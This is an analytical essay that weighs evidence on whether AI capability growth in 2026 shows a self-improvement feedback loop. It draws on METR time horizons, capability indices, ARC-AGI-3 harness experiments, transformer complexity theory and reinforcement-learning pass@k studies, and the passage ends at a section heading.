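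On November 20, METR released a new version of its time horizon evaluation, which adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. They did much worse on tasks that a program couldn't mark. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble the parts of research that people still do, so a longer time horizon on coding tasks may overstate how close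 AI is to carrying out the whole research process.

### Is the doubling time still shrinking?

Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart, whereas a runaway loop would keep shortening the doubling time.

| Date of estimate | Period it covers | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| August 2025 | 2024 only | About 185 days |
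| August 2025 | 2025 only | About 135 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| June 2026 | Recent models | About 4 months |
| November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months |

The first figure is METR's original one. Greenblatt (2025) gives the two from August 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the 89-day figure comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. Anthropic gave the June figure in *When AI builds itself*, and Faisal reports the latest one.

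The doubling time in the table fell by more than half in less than a year, to 89 days in January 2026, but later estimates don't continue this apparent runaway. They are slightly longer, though the methods differ and the uncertainties are large enough that the pace may have stayed the same. The January figure also depended on the period chosen, since METR got 131 days when it started the calculation in 2023 instead of 2024.

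The pace also appears steady across individual models in 2026. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. If GPT-6 Astra's was about 40 hours when it came out in September, the horizon doubled 1.7 times in seven months, or about once every four months. This estimate is rough because METR changed its tasks in between and the 40-hour figure is second-hand.

Progress was steady, but fast enough to surprise well-informed people. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a forecast from the start of 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Opus 4.6 reached half the median prediction within weeks, and Astra apparently reached about 40 hours months before the year ended. The forecaster had given a lot of weight to the slower trend since 2019, so the error is evidence that the faster trend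 of 2024 and 2025 was real, but not that progress accelerated further.

Increased use of reinforcement learning could plausibly explain the faster trend without AI improving itself. In 2024 the laboratories began to expand it from a very small share of their training compute. *METR Time Horizons* argues that this can produce rapid gains for a few years, until reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute and can grow only as fast as the total. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, with a return to doublings every seven months. The November figure shows no slowdown. If the pace holds through 2027, this explanation will look considerably weaker, and more of the progress will have to be explained by better methods, possibly found with AI's help.

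### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's chart covers mostly software work. The ECI is broader and draws on 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count. To calculate it, Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single level of ability and each benchmark a level of difficulty, then finds the values that best fit all the published results. This means a model can be scored without being run on every benchmark, and the index can keep rising after older benchmarks have become too easy. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

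The index has also been rising faster since early 2024. Epoch estimates a rise of about 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The difference could reflect a slight acceleration, or it could come from the choice of tests or starting date. Neither figure resembles the doubling of speed METR estimated for Anthropic.

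The ECI and METR's time horizon show similar rates of progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. At that rate, gaining 14 to 16.4 points a year would double the horizon every 3.7 to 4.3 months, close to METR's later figures. The agreement is reassuring but not fully independent, because the rule was derived from models that appear in both series, and both rely on tasks with checkable answers.

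Both series bend upward in 2024. This is the clearest acceleration in the public record, and it probably began before AI was much use to the people developing it, since Cunningham and colleagues note a lack of clear evidence that AI helped engineers even in early 2025. That timing counts against a chain reaction as the cause. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which people invented, are far more likely causes.

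*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody can show that the step from 140 to 145 ECI points is as large as the step from 150 to 155. Benchmarks can rank models without showing how much better one is than another. An apparent acceleration could therefore come from a part of the scale where each point takes a smaller improvement to gain, and a steady line could hide a real acceleration.

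Time horizons partly avoid this problem because hours have a fixed meaning. But going from one hour to two may require much more new ability than going from one month to two, or much less. Todd notes that many people expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because a model that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months. A reader replied that junior programmers who handle tasks of several weeks don't automatically become good at leading projects that last years. If horizons do grow the way those people expect, METR's chart could show task length shooting up even though the underlying improvement was steady and AI wasn't speeding up AI research.

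### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

The best candidate for a break in the trend in 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, had been rising in a nearly straight line. Mythos then represented about six months of progress in two months, by Todd's reading.

The size of the break depends heavily on where the new trend is assumed to begin. Anthropic calculated in the model's system card that the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. A difference this large means that most of the evidence for a break comes from Mythos. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the earlier trend.

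Sceptics reply that Mythos was close to the trend on the broader ECI, and Marcus relies on a chart by Naam to support this. But a reader of Todd's article pointed out that the chart converts Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale, so it isn't a separate test of the model. The chart is still useful because it compares Mythos with other companies' models. Anthropic had been behind on the index, so much of its large jump was catching up, and the gain for the industry was much smaller.

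METR's tests provide better evidence of a jump, at least for software. Todd had named the model's horizon at 80% success as the key result to watch, and expected about six hours. Naam gives METR's result as four hours, which is still four times the figure for Opus 4.6, from two months earlier. At one doubling every four months, a fourfold increase would take eight months. Part of the increase may have been catching up, since Opus 4.6 was on or slightly below the 80% trend.

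Todd considers four possible causes: chance or catching up, an unusually large training run, a general skill at long tasks that will keep producing gains, and help from AI in Anthropic's research. He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times as large, and a laboratory can't repeat such an increase every few months.

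The help from AI looks too small to explain the jump. Anthropic's staff estimated in an informal survey that Mythos made them four times as productive. Todd, like Greenblatt, thinks the true figure was nearer 1.6, which would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times because research also needs compute. Making six months of progress in two months would require a threefold speedup. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify, but kept the details secret.

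The models that followed Mythos are more informative than Mythos itself, because a bigger training run would raise the capability trend line once without changing its slope, whereas feedback should make the slope steeper. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone can be read as a single step at Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the same data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. If this is right, the acceleration was moderate, and an estimate that leaves out the jump would exaggerate it.

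### Reality against *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, made dated predictions about a runaway process. Mowshowitz and Naam have both compared these predictions with what has happened, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Naam compares the scenario with actual progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. In the scenario's fast version, models could complete software tasks that take several months by late 2026, and more than a year by the end of 2027. GPT-6 Astra reportedly completes tasks that take a working week. Reaching two months, or about nine weeks, would require roughly three more doublings, which would take a year at the present pace. By this measure, progress is about a year behind the scenario.

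The gap is much wider for everyday research than for benchmarks. Naam calculates from the companies' own data that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that the scenario overestimated these lengths more than a hundredfold. Some of this gap was foreseeable, and the scenario came with a caveat that real work might differ from the benchmark. METR's times are those of generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a laboratory. But a tenfold correction leaves most of the gap unexplained.

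METR found that Anthropic's research progress had become roughly twice as fast. Mowshowitz says this is several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Both comparisons could be correct. AI may have begun to speed up research before it could handle the long projects required in the scenario, for example by doing thousands of short tasks under human direction. In that case the loop needs less autonomy than it does in the scenario. Or the estimate for Anthropic may be too high, in which case actual progress is behind the scenario in both comparisons. Task lengths are public, but most of the evidence on Anthropic's speed isn't, so the public record can't settle this.

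### The Navier–Stokes proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's proof describes one that does, as a vortex tightens and its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

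About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A successful check makes a gap in the logic very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

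By September 22, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct, NPR reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, had not accepted it at the time of the announcement. That is little evidence against the proof, because the institute's rules require a two-year wait after publication.

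The result's originality is disputed. Martin Hairer, one of the mathematicians NPR interviewed, said everyone had agreed that this would be the next prize problem to be solved. OpenAI started work after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem, which turned out to concern a different set of equations. Quanta Magazine, in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), called the result massive but "not without controversy". Gebru and Bender, in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (2026), an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, argue that the year's mathematical results were less novel than they appeared. The mathematicians NPR interviewed complained instead that the 166-page manuscript is so hard to read that they have learned very little from it.

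The proof is important evidence about whether transformers have a ceiling. It is hard to argue that language models can only rearrange known solutions if one of them has settled a problem that defeated experts for decades, even if the experts were getting close. The proof is much weaker evidence of a chain reaction. People chose the problem, a computer could check the answer, and OpenAI paid for an enormous amount of computation. Few problems in AI research are so clearly stated and so easy to check. A single proof also can't show how fast progress is or whether it is accelerating.

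### Causes and unreleased models

OpenAI had not released the model that found the proof, so public charts could not have included it. Such gaps matter most when progress is fast. If a laboratory uses a new model for several months before releasing it, the public record is several months behind the models that the feedback loop depends on. Adding unreleased models slightly raised one estimate of Anthropic's progress. Anthropic had earlier estimated that progress on its index was 1.7 times as fast as before October 2025, and the figure was 1.9 times after METR added newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is 1.5 to 2.8, so the two estimates are compatible.

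Public scores also don't show why a model improved. The same ten-point gain could come from a larger training run, a better algorithm, a new harness or more computation when the model is used. Marcus thinks much of the recent improvement came from code interpreters and other conventional software around the models. In an analysis summarised by Naam, Garicano and Imas found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic, though they left open how much came from AI. Researchers would need to know how much compute and labour went into each model to separate these causes, but the companies keep most of this information secret.

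For the same reason, the steady rise of the ECI since 2024 doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI. AI may contribute little, or its contribution may be growing just fast enough to offset harder problems and the fading gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data that could help distinguish these possibilities, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

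## What longer context, tools and longer reasoning add to a transformer

Training runs are secret, but anyone with access to a model can change the software around it without changing its weights. Researchers can therefore publicly test how much a harness, a longer context window or more reasoning adds to what a model can do. The results bear on a common objection to talk of superintelligence, that these additions make a transformer more useful but don't change how it thinks.

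Techzine calls the additions "plumbing" around a "fundamentally probabilistic" design. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that scaling language models "won't be nearly enough" and that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, needs many inventions not yet made. Two leading researchers, Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, also doubt that scale will be enough, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

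One objection is that a transformer given tools, longer context and more time to reason still predicts each token by the same calculation as before, only more often and with better notes. A person with a notebook, a calculator and a free week can finish work they couldn't do in their head in a minute, but we wouldn't say the notebook had made them cleverer. If superintelligence requires a different kind of thinking, better equipment won't supply it, and a chart of the ever longer tasks that models can complete may mostly reflect better equipment.

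This argument conflates three claims: that the weights don't change, that the computation behind each token doesn't change, and that the whole system can't solve new kinds of problems. The first two are largely true, but the third doesn't follow from them, and both theory and experiments count against it.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and processes all positions within a layer in parallel, so a longer input adds more work but no more sequential steps. Theorists model a single pass as a circuit of fixed depth. Nearly all known results place such a pass within a class of problems called TC⁰, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits that use simple logic and majority votes can solve it with a constant number of layers for inputs of any length, and with a size that grows no faster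 than a fixed power of that length.

TC⁰ includes sorting a list and multiplying two long numbers. It probably excludes problems in which many changes happen one after another. Suppose someone lays out five cards and reads out a long list of rearrangements. The obvious way to find the final order is to apply them one by one, and researchers widely believe that TC⁰ circuits offer no shortcut that works for lists of every length.

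Written steps remove this limit, because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. The model can write down the order of the cards after each rearrangement, so it only has to work out one rearrangement at a time. If a model has 100 layers and writes 10,000 tokens, it can perform up to a million layers of computation in sequence, although each token still gets only 100.

Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) showed that the gain from written steps depends on how their number grows with n, the length of the input. If the number of steps is proportional to log n, they add little. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), by Li and colleagues, proved that a number of steps proportional to n is enough for the card problem. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises Merrill and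 Sabharwal's result as showing that transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P if the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Sorting a list |
| Proportional to log n | At most problems that need very little memory | A route through one-way streets is probably still out of reach |
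| Proportional to n | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do | Tracking the five cards |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n | Finding the output of any logic circuit |
| Unlimited | Everything a computer can do | Running any program |

If the complexity classes really differ, as most theorists believe but nobody has proved, these theorems show that a system built by repeating an unchanged step can solve kinds of problems that a single step can't. Similarly, a computer processor has a short list of simple instructions, and its power comes from carrying out billions of them in sequence with a memory to hold the results. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the single-pass limit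 as an example of an old objection that researchers have since overcome.

But the theorems show only that some set of weights could do this, and training may not find those weights. They also allow any number of steps, while a real context window holds a limited number of tokens. And a problem in P can still be far beyond any existing system, so a result about P is no evidence that a model can do AI research.

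Future designs may also change how a model computes each token. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such a model can carry out any deterministic computation that a transformer can do by writing out steps, using as many loops as there are written steps.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

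*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple, challenged the value of written reasoning. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The models' accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size. The researchers saw this as an intrinsic limit of chain-of-thought reasoning.

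Critics blamed the test conditions, under which the models couldn't use tools, had to write out every move and could run out of room for the answer. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would produce a perfect list only about 36% of the time. A low score on such a puzzle shows that a model can't reliably carry out the method by itself, though it may still understand it. That is a real weakness in a system that people want to leave alone with long projects.

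Newer models still have this weakness. *When extended reasoning fails*, a presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared the states that a model claimed to have reached in a problem with the states that its own moves led to. The two stopped matching somewhere between 19 and 31 steps, and the presentation recommends handing longer problems to an exact program. *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses logic problems in which every step requires all the information given so far. As the problems got deeper, the success rate per step fell faster and faster for small models, but frontier models partly avoided this decline.

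Tools matter here because a model that can write and run a short program doesn't have to track the disks itself. The program makes every move correctly, whether the puzzle takes ten moves or ten thousand. The Apple result is therefore decent evidence about a transformer working only in text, but weak evidence about the systems laboratories use for research.

### Small error rates and long tasks

The same kind of model, making the same kinds of mistakes less often, could produce METR's whole trend, so longer tasks alone are not evidence of a new kind of thinking. Because errors compound, a model with a small error rate e per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/e steps. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.016% would increase that length from 69 steps to about 4,400, which is six doublings.

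If the harness runs tests that catch half of the model's mistakes before they do any damage, the length of task the model has an even chance of completing doubles, just as it would if the model made half as many mistakes.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution alone by giving models all the knowledge and the plan they needed for a long task. Small gains in accuracy per step let models complete much longer tasks. But the steps were not independent, because models were more likely to make a mistake when the context already contained their own mistakes. Making models larger did not eliminate this problem, though letting them reason before each answer reduced the effect of earlier mistakes on later steps.

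### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

METR's data offer another way to look for a change in how models work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h),

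where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also predicts that the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the horizon for 50%, and that the horizon for 99% is about one seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured horizons at 80% and 50% were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took the good fit as a sign that a long task is a chain of subtasks, any of which can ruin the attempt, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant rate would predict.

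Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is e^(−(t/λ)^κ). At κ = 1 the risk of failure is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. He estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. More capable models had far lower error rates overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord replaced the constant rate with Hamilton's result, while noting that METR's curve fits the data slightly better. The two curves differ greatly when high reliability is required, with Hamilton's giving a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's.

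Hamilton's result is weaker statistical support for the unchanged-cognition view than it first seemed. It showed that years of progress had made models fail less often without changing the pattern of their failures, but in November *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that curves of this kind can't reveal whether risk falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, half are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the agent's risk of failure is constant within every task. The agent then completes 72% of one-hour tasks, 56% of two-hour tasks and 47% of three-hour tasks. Read as a single survival curve, these rates make the risk seem to fall from 28% in the first hour to 22% in the second and 16% in the third, because hard tasks make up a shrinking share of the successes.

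Repeated attempts can help separate these explanations. In the example, two attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed 56% of the time, the same rate as a single attempt at a two-hour task. If risk fell within tasks, double successes would be rarer than two-hour successes, and if it rose, they would be more common. Zhao applied this test to METR's runs and found no model whose 95% interval clearly indicated falling risk. For five frontier models in METR's older data, the intervals indicated rising risk. This could mean that errors compound, or only that longer tasks are harder for AI than the human times suggest. In the newer data, the result disappears when Zhao uses only the tasks on which METR timed people directly.

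Zhao's paper is new and depends on several assumptions he can't check, but the mathematical objection is enough to remove Hamilton's support for the view. Repeated runs also count against the simplest version of the idea that failures are random slips. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that a model always succeeded or always failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Success therefore depends heavily on the task, which suggests that part of the growth in time horizons comes from models learning to do tasks they previously couldn't do at all.

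### The same model in different harnesses

The clearest experiment on harnesses uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. Untrained people solved all 135 games, while every frontier model scored below 1% at launch in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The scoring penalises trial and error, so a model that needs ten times as many actions as the human reference player gets 1% for that level instead of 10%.

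In July, OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol and described the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again before every move. It also deleted the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarizes the earlier history. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

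ARC Prize itself then tested GPT-6 Astra in both kinds of harness, on games that it does not publish. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The provider's harness also preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
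| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no extra reasoning in the provider's harness beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard one by 34 points. On games that Astra solved in both, the provider's harness used 49% fewer tokens and was 3.66 times as fast. The weights were the same in both, so if "cognition" means the weights, it did not change, yet the system went from failing many games to solving nearly all of them. The provider's harness supplied no strategy for the games. It mainly let the model build on its earlier conclusions, which is a large part of what people mean by thinking a problem through.

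Many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. In the official harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still well above the March scores, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records an intermediate score of 30.16% in July. Better models therefore account for much of the progress, even when the harness offers little help. An elaborate harness can also fail completely with a weaker model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a hand-built harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game.

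Models can also use tools to build more tools. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a harness that records the whole history of a game in a file, which the model can search with code. One agent wrote a program to replay every past action and check whether its theory of the game predicted what had happened. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the model wrote a navigation program for a maze game, then added one for combat and another to predict the paths of moving guards. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the developers of Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, reports a similar jump in score for Opus 5, which wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. The 99.95% is the vendor's own figure, and ARC Prize measured Opus 5's 30.16% on different games, so the difference between the two scores doesn't reliably measure how much the tools added.

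People invented these harnesses, as Techzine says, but the model increasingly made the useful tools inside them, and nobody had to know the rules of the game to provide those tools. The ARC Prize Foundation expects the best harness ideas to become part of the models themselves, as happened with chain-of-thought reasoning.

Astra's result is limited evidence about superintelligence. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December, so the test could no longer separate the best systems in their own harnesses.

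### Why a longer context is not the same as a better memory

Models often make poor use of a large context window. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents. When the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy. Many models also invented more answers about people or things that did not appear in the documents. One model showed no loss, so the decline is not inevitable at those lengths.

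*ATLAS* (2026) extends the comparison to a million tokens. Scores for most of its 26 models decline steadily up to 128,000 tokens, but beyond that length some drop suddenly. Reasoning models score higher on average at every length. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 were least accurate when the decisive sentence was near the middle of the text, a weakness researchers had already found in earlier models.

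*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that longer training windows help up to a point and then make models worse, both at predicting text and at answering questions from memory. This helps explain the ARC-AGI-3 results. Compaction and searchable logs keep the context short and relevant, and PRO-LONG came within two to four points of the best earlier harnesses using roughly a fifth of the tokens. What a model can do over a long project depends more on having the right part of the record available when it needs it than on how much text fits in its window.

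### Fixed weights and learning after deployment

The claim that the weights don't change matters most for learning on the job. People get better at a job by doing it, but a deployed model has to rely on what its harness saves.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) tests whether agents can learn in this way. It gives them visual puzzles and later returns to the same kinds of puzzle, so an agent that saved its solution could reuse it without spending any of its budget. One system solved nearly every puzzle, but after it had seen every kind of task, it still spent 13.6% of its budget on each puzzle it solved, compared with 17.5% without the memory. The system had written down a rule for every task, but the harness showed the model only six saved notes at a time and selected them before receiving the next task, so the right rule was among them on only 40 of 154 occasions.

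Another agent, OpenClaw, never moved anything into its long-term memory. For one of the systems, even explicit instructions to write, test, save and reuse a program for each puzzle brought no measurable saving. *Continual-ARC* attributes these failures to both the model's judgement about what to keep and the prompts in the harness, and finds that the harnesses were capable of much better results. These look more like engineering faults than limits of the transformer, and a better way of choosing notes would fix at least the first system's main problem. But saving notes is different from acquiring a skill, and a model that has to reread its notes each time it returns to a subject may never become as fluent as someone who has practised it for years.

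The transformer design doesn't require fixed weights, and developers can train a model further at any time. Faisal partly credits the gains in the 2026 ARC Prize competition to test-time adaptation, in which a system adapts to a task while working on it. For the leading commercial models, though, lasting improvements to the weights still come mainly from new training runs.

### Whether unchanged cognition would rule out a loop

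Even if a harness never changes how a model thinks, a self-improvement loop could still run, because the loop's gains go into the weights of the next model. The loop needs a model that does useful research, and a model can do more of it with a harness that halves its error rate or lets it retrieve the results of last week's experiments.

Fixed weights would slow such a loop, because models could gain lasting skills only in the next training run. Agents that reliably kept and reused their discoveries could run part of the loop within hours or days. The poor results in *Continual-ARC* are therefore evidence against a very fast loop, but they have little bearing on a slow one.

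The view would be a serious obstacle if AI research needed some ability that longer context, tools and longer reasoning can't supply. Newport believes that superintelligence depends on major inventions and dismisses as a "trope" the idea that models will make them, but he doesn't identify what would stop them. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* is more specific. In the experiments it reviews, running more copies of a model makes work faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. Naam accepts that the data are limited. If AI research advances mainly through rare conceptual breakthroughs, a million copies of a model that can't make one may be little better than a hundred, and the pace of research would still depend on people. If it advances mainly through many small, testable improvements, models could still do most of the work even if their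 cognition never changed.

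## Whether models gain new abilities from reinforcement learning and from training on their own output

A self-improvement loop needs each new model to do things the last one couldn't. Developers used to get most of this progress by training models to predict more and more human-written text, but the supply of such text is limited. The main alternatives are reinforcement learning and training on text generated by earlier models. Researchers disagree about how much new ability either adds.

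### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model usually makes several attempts at a problem, and a program marks each attempt right or wrong. A model that scores better afterwards may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable at problems it could already solve now and then. Researchers try to tell the difference with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success,

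pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. With one attempt per problem, the versions trained by reinforcement learning did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

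Training can raise the number of problems a model solves with one attempt at each while lowering the number it solves with many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of ten problems per attempt, and training raises this to 90% on eight of them but lowers it to zero on the other two. With one attempt at each problem, the expected number solved rises from 0.1 to 7.2. With 256 attempts at each, it falls from 9.2 to 8.

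The base models' correct answers weren't just guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 problems that a base model rarely solved, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of them. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests. Base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that training had not produced new reasoning. However, Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

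The experiments were small by the standards of the leading laboratories. Yue and colleagues compared six training methods using 2,000 problems and eight attempts at each. Raising the number of attempts to 32 helped slightly, and they left open whether a model trained for much longer could eventually overtake the base model. They also suggested trying tasks in which a model acts, receives the result and acts again, because these could give it experiences missing from its original training text. Their paper is good evidence about modest training on problems with short, definite answers, but weak evidence of a limit on reinforcement learning in general. The same method has produced game-playing systems that found new strategies and surpassed the best human players.

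Later work helps explain why language models tend to stay within their earlier range of abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if no attempt at a problem succeeds, the training procedure has nothing to reinforce. If the model has a 1% chance of success per attempt, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 8% of the time. The model therefore learns least from the problems that could teach it most. The paper proposes a curriculum that organises training so that the model becomes able to solve hard problems. A game-playing system that trains against copies of itself gets a curriculum automatically, because its opponent is always about as good as it is. Models that generate their own tasks could do something similar if they can judge which tasks are slightly too hard for them.

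*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that, in a test with 3,000 problems, a model trained with a standard method could no longer solve many problems that the base model could occasionally solve. A modified method preserved those solutions by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on problems where successes were rare. This suggests that the narrowing Yue and colleagues found is partly a fixable fault in the training method. However, preserving old solutions is easier than finding new ones, and the modified method was only a proof of concept.

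The difference between reliability and new ability matters less for a chain reaction than this dispute suggests. Suppose all ten steps of a project must succeed. A model with a 1% chance per step would finish once in 10^20 attempts, while one with a 90% chance would finish 35% of the time. Nobody can pay for 10^20 attempts, so training has in practice created the ability to do the project. The first model could do comparably well only if something checked each step before the model started the next. With 256 attempts per step, it would then finish about 45% of the time. Yue and colleagues make a related point about their own measure, noting that even random text would contain the right answer given an astronomical number of attempts.

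Greater reliability can therefore make models far more useful to a laboratory, but it may not be enough if AI research depends on ideas that the base model would almost never produce.

### How much a model learns per unit of computing power

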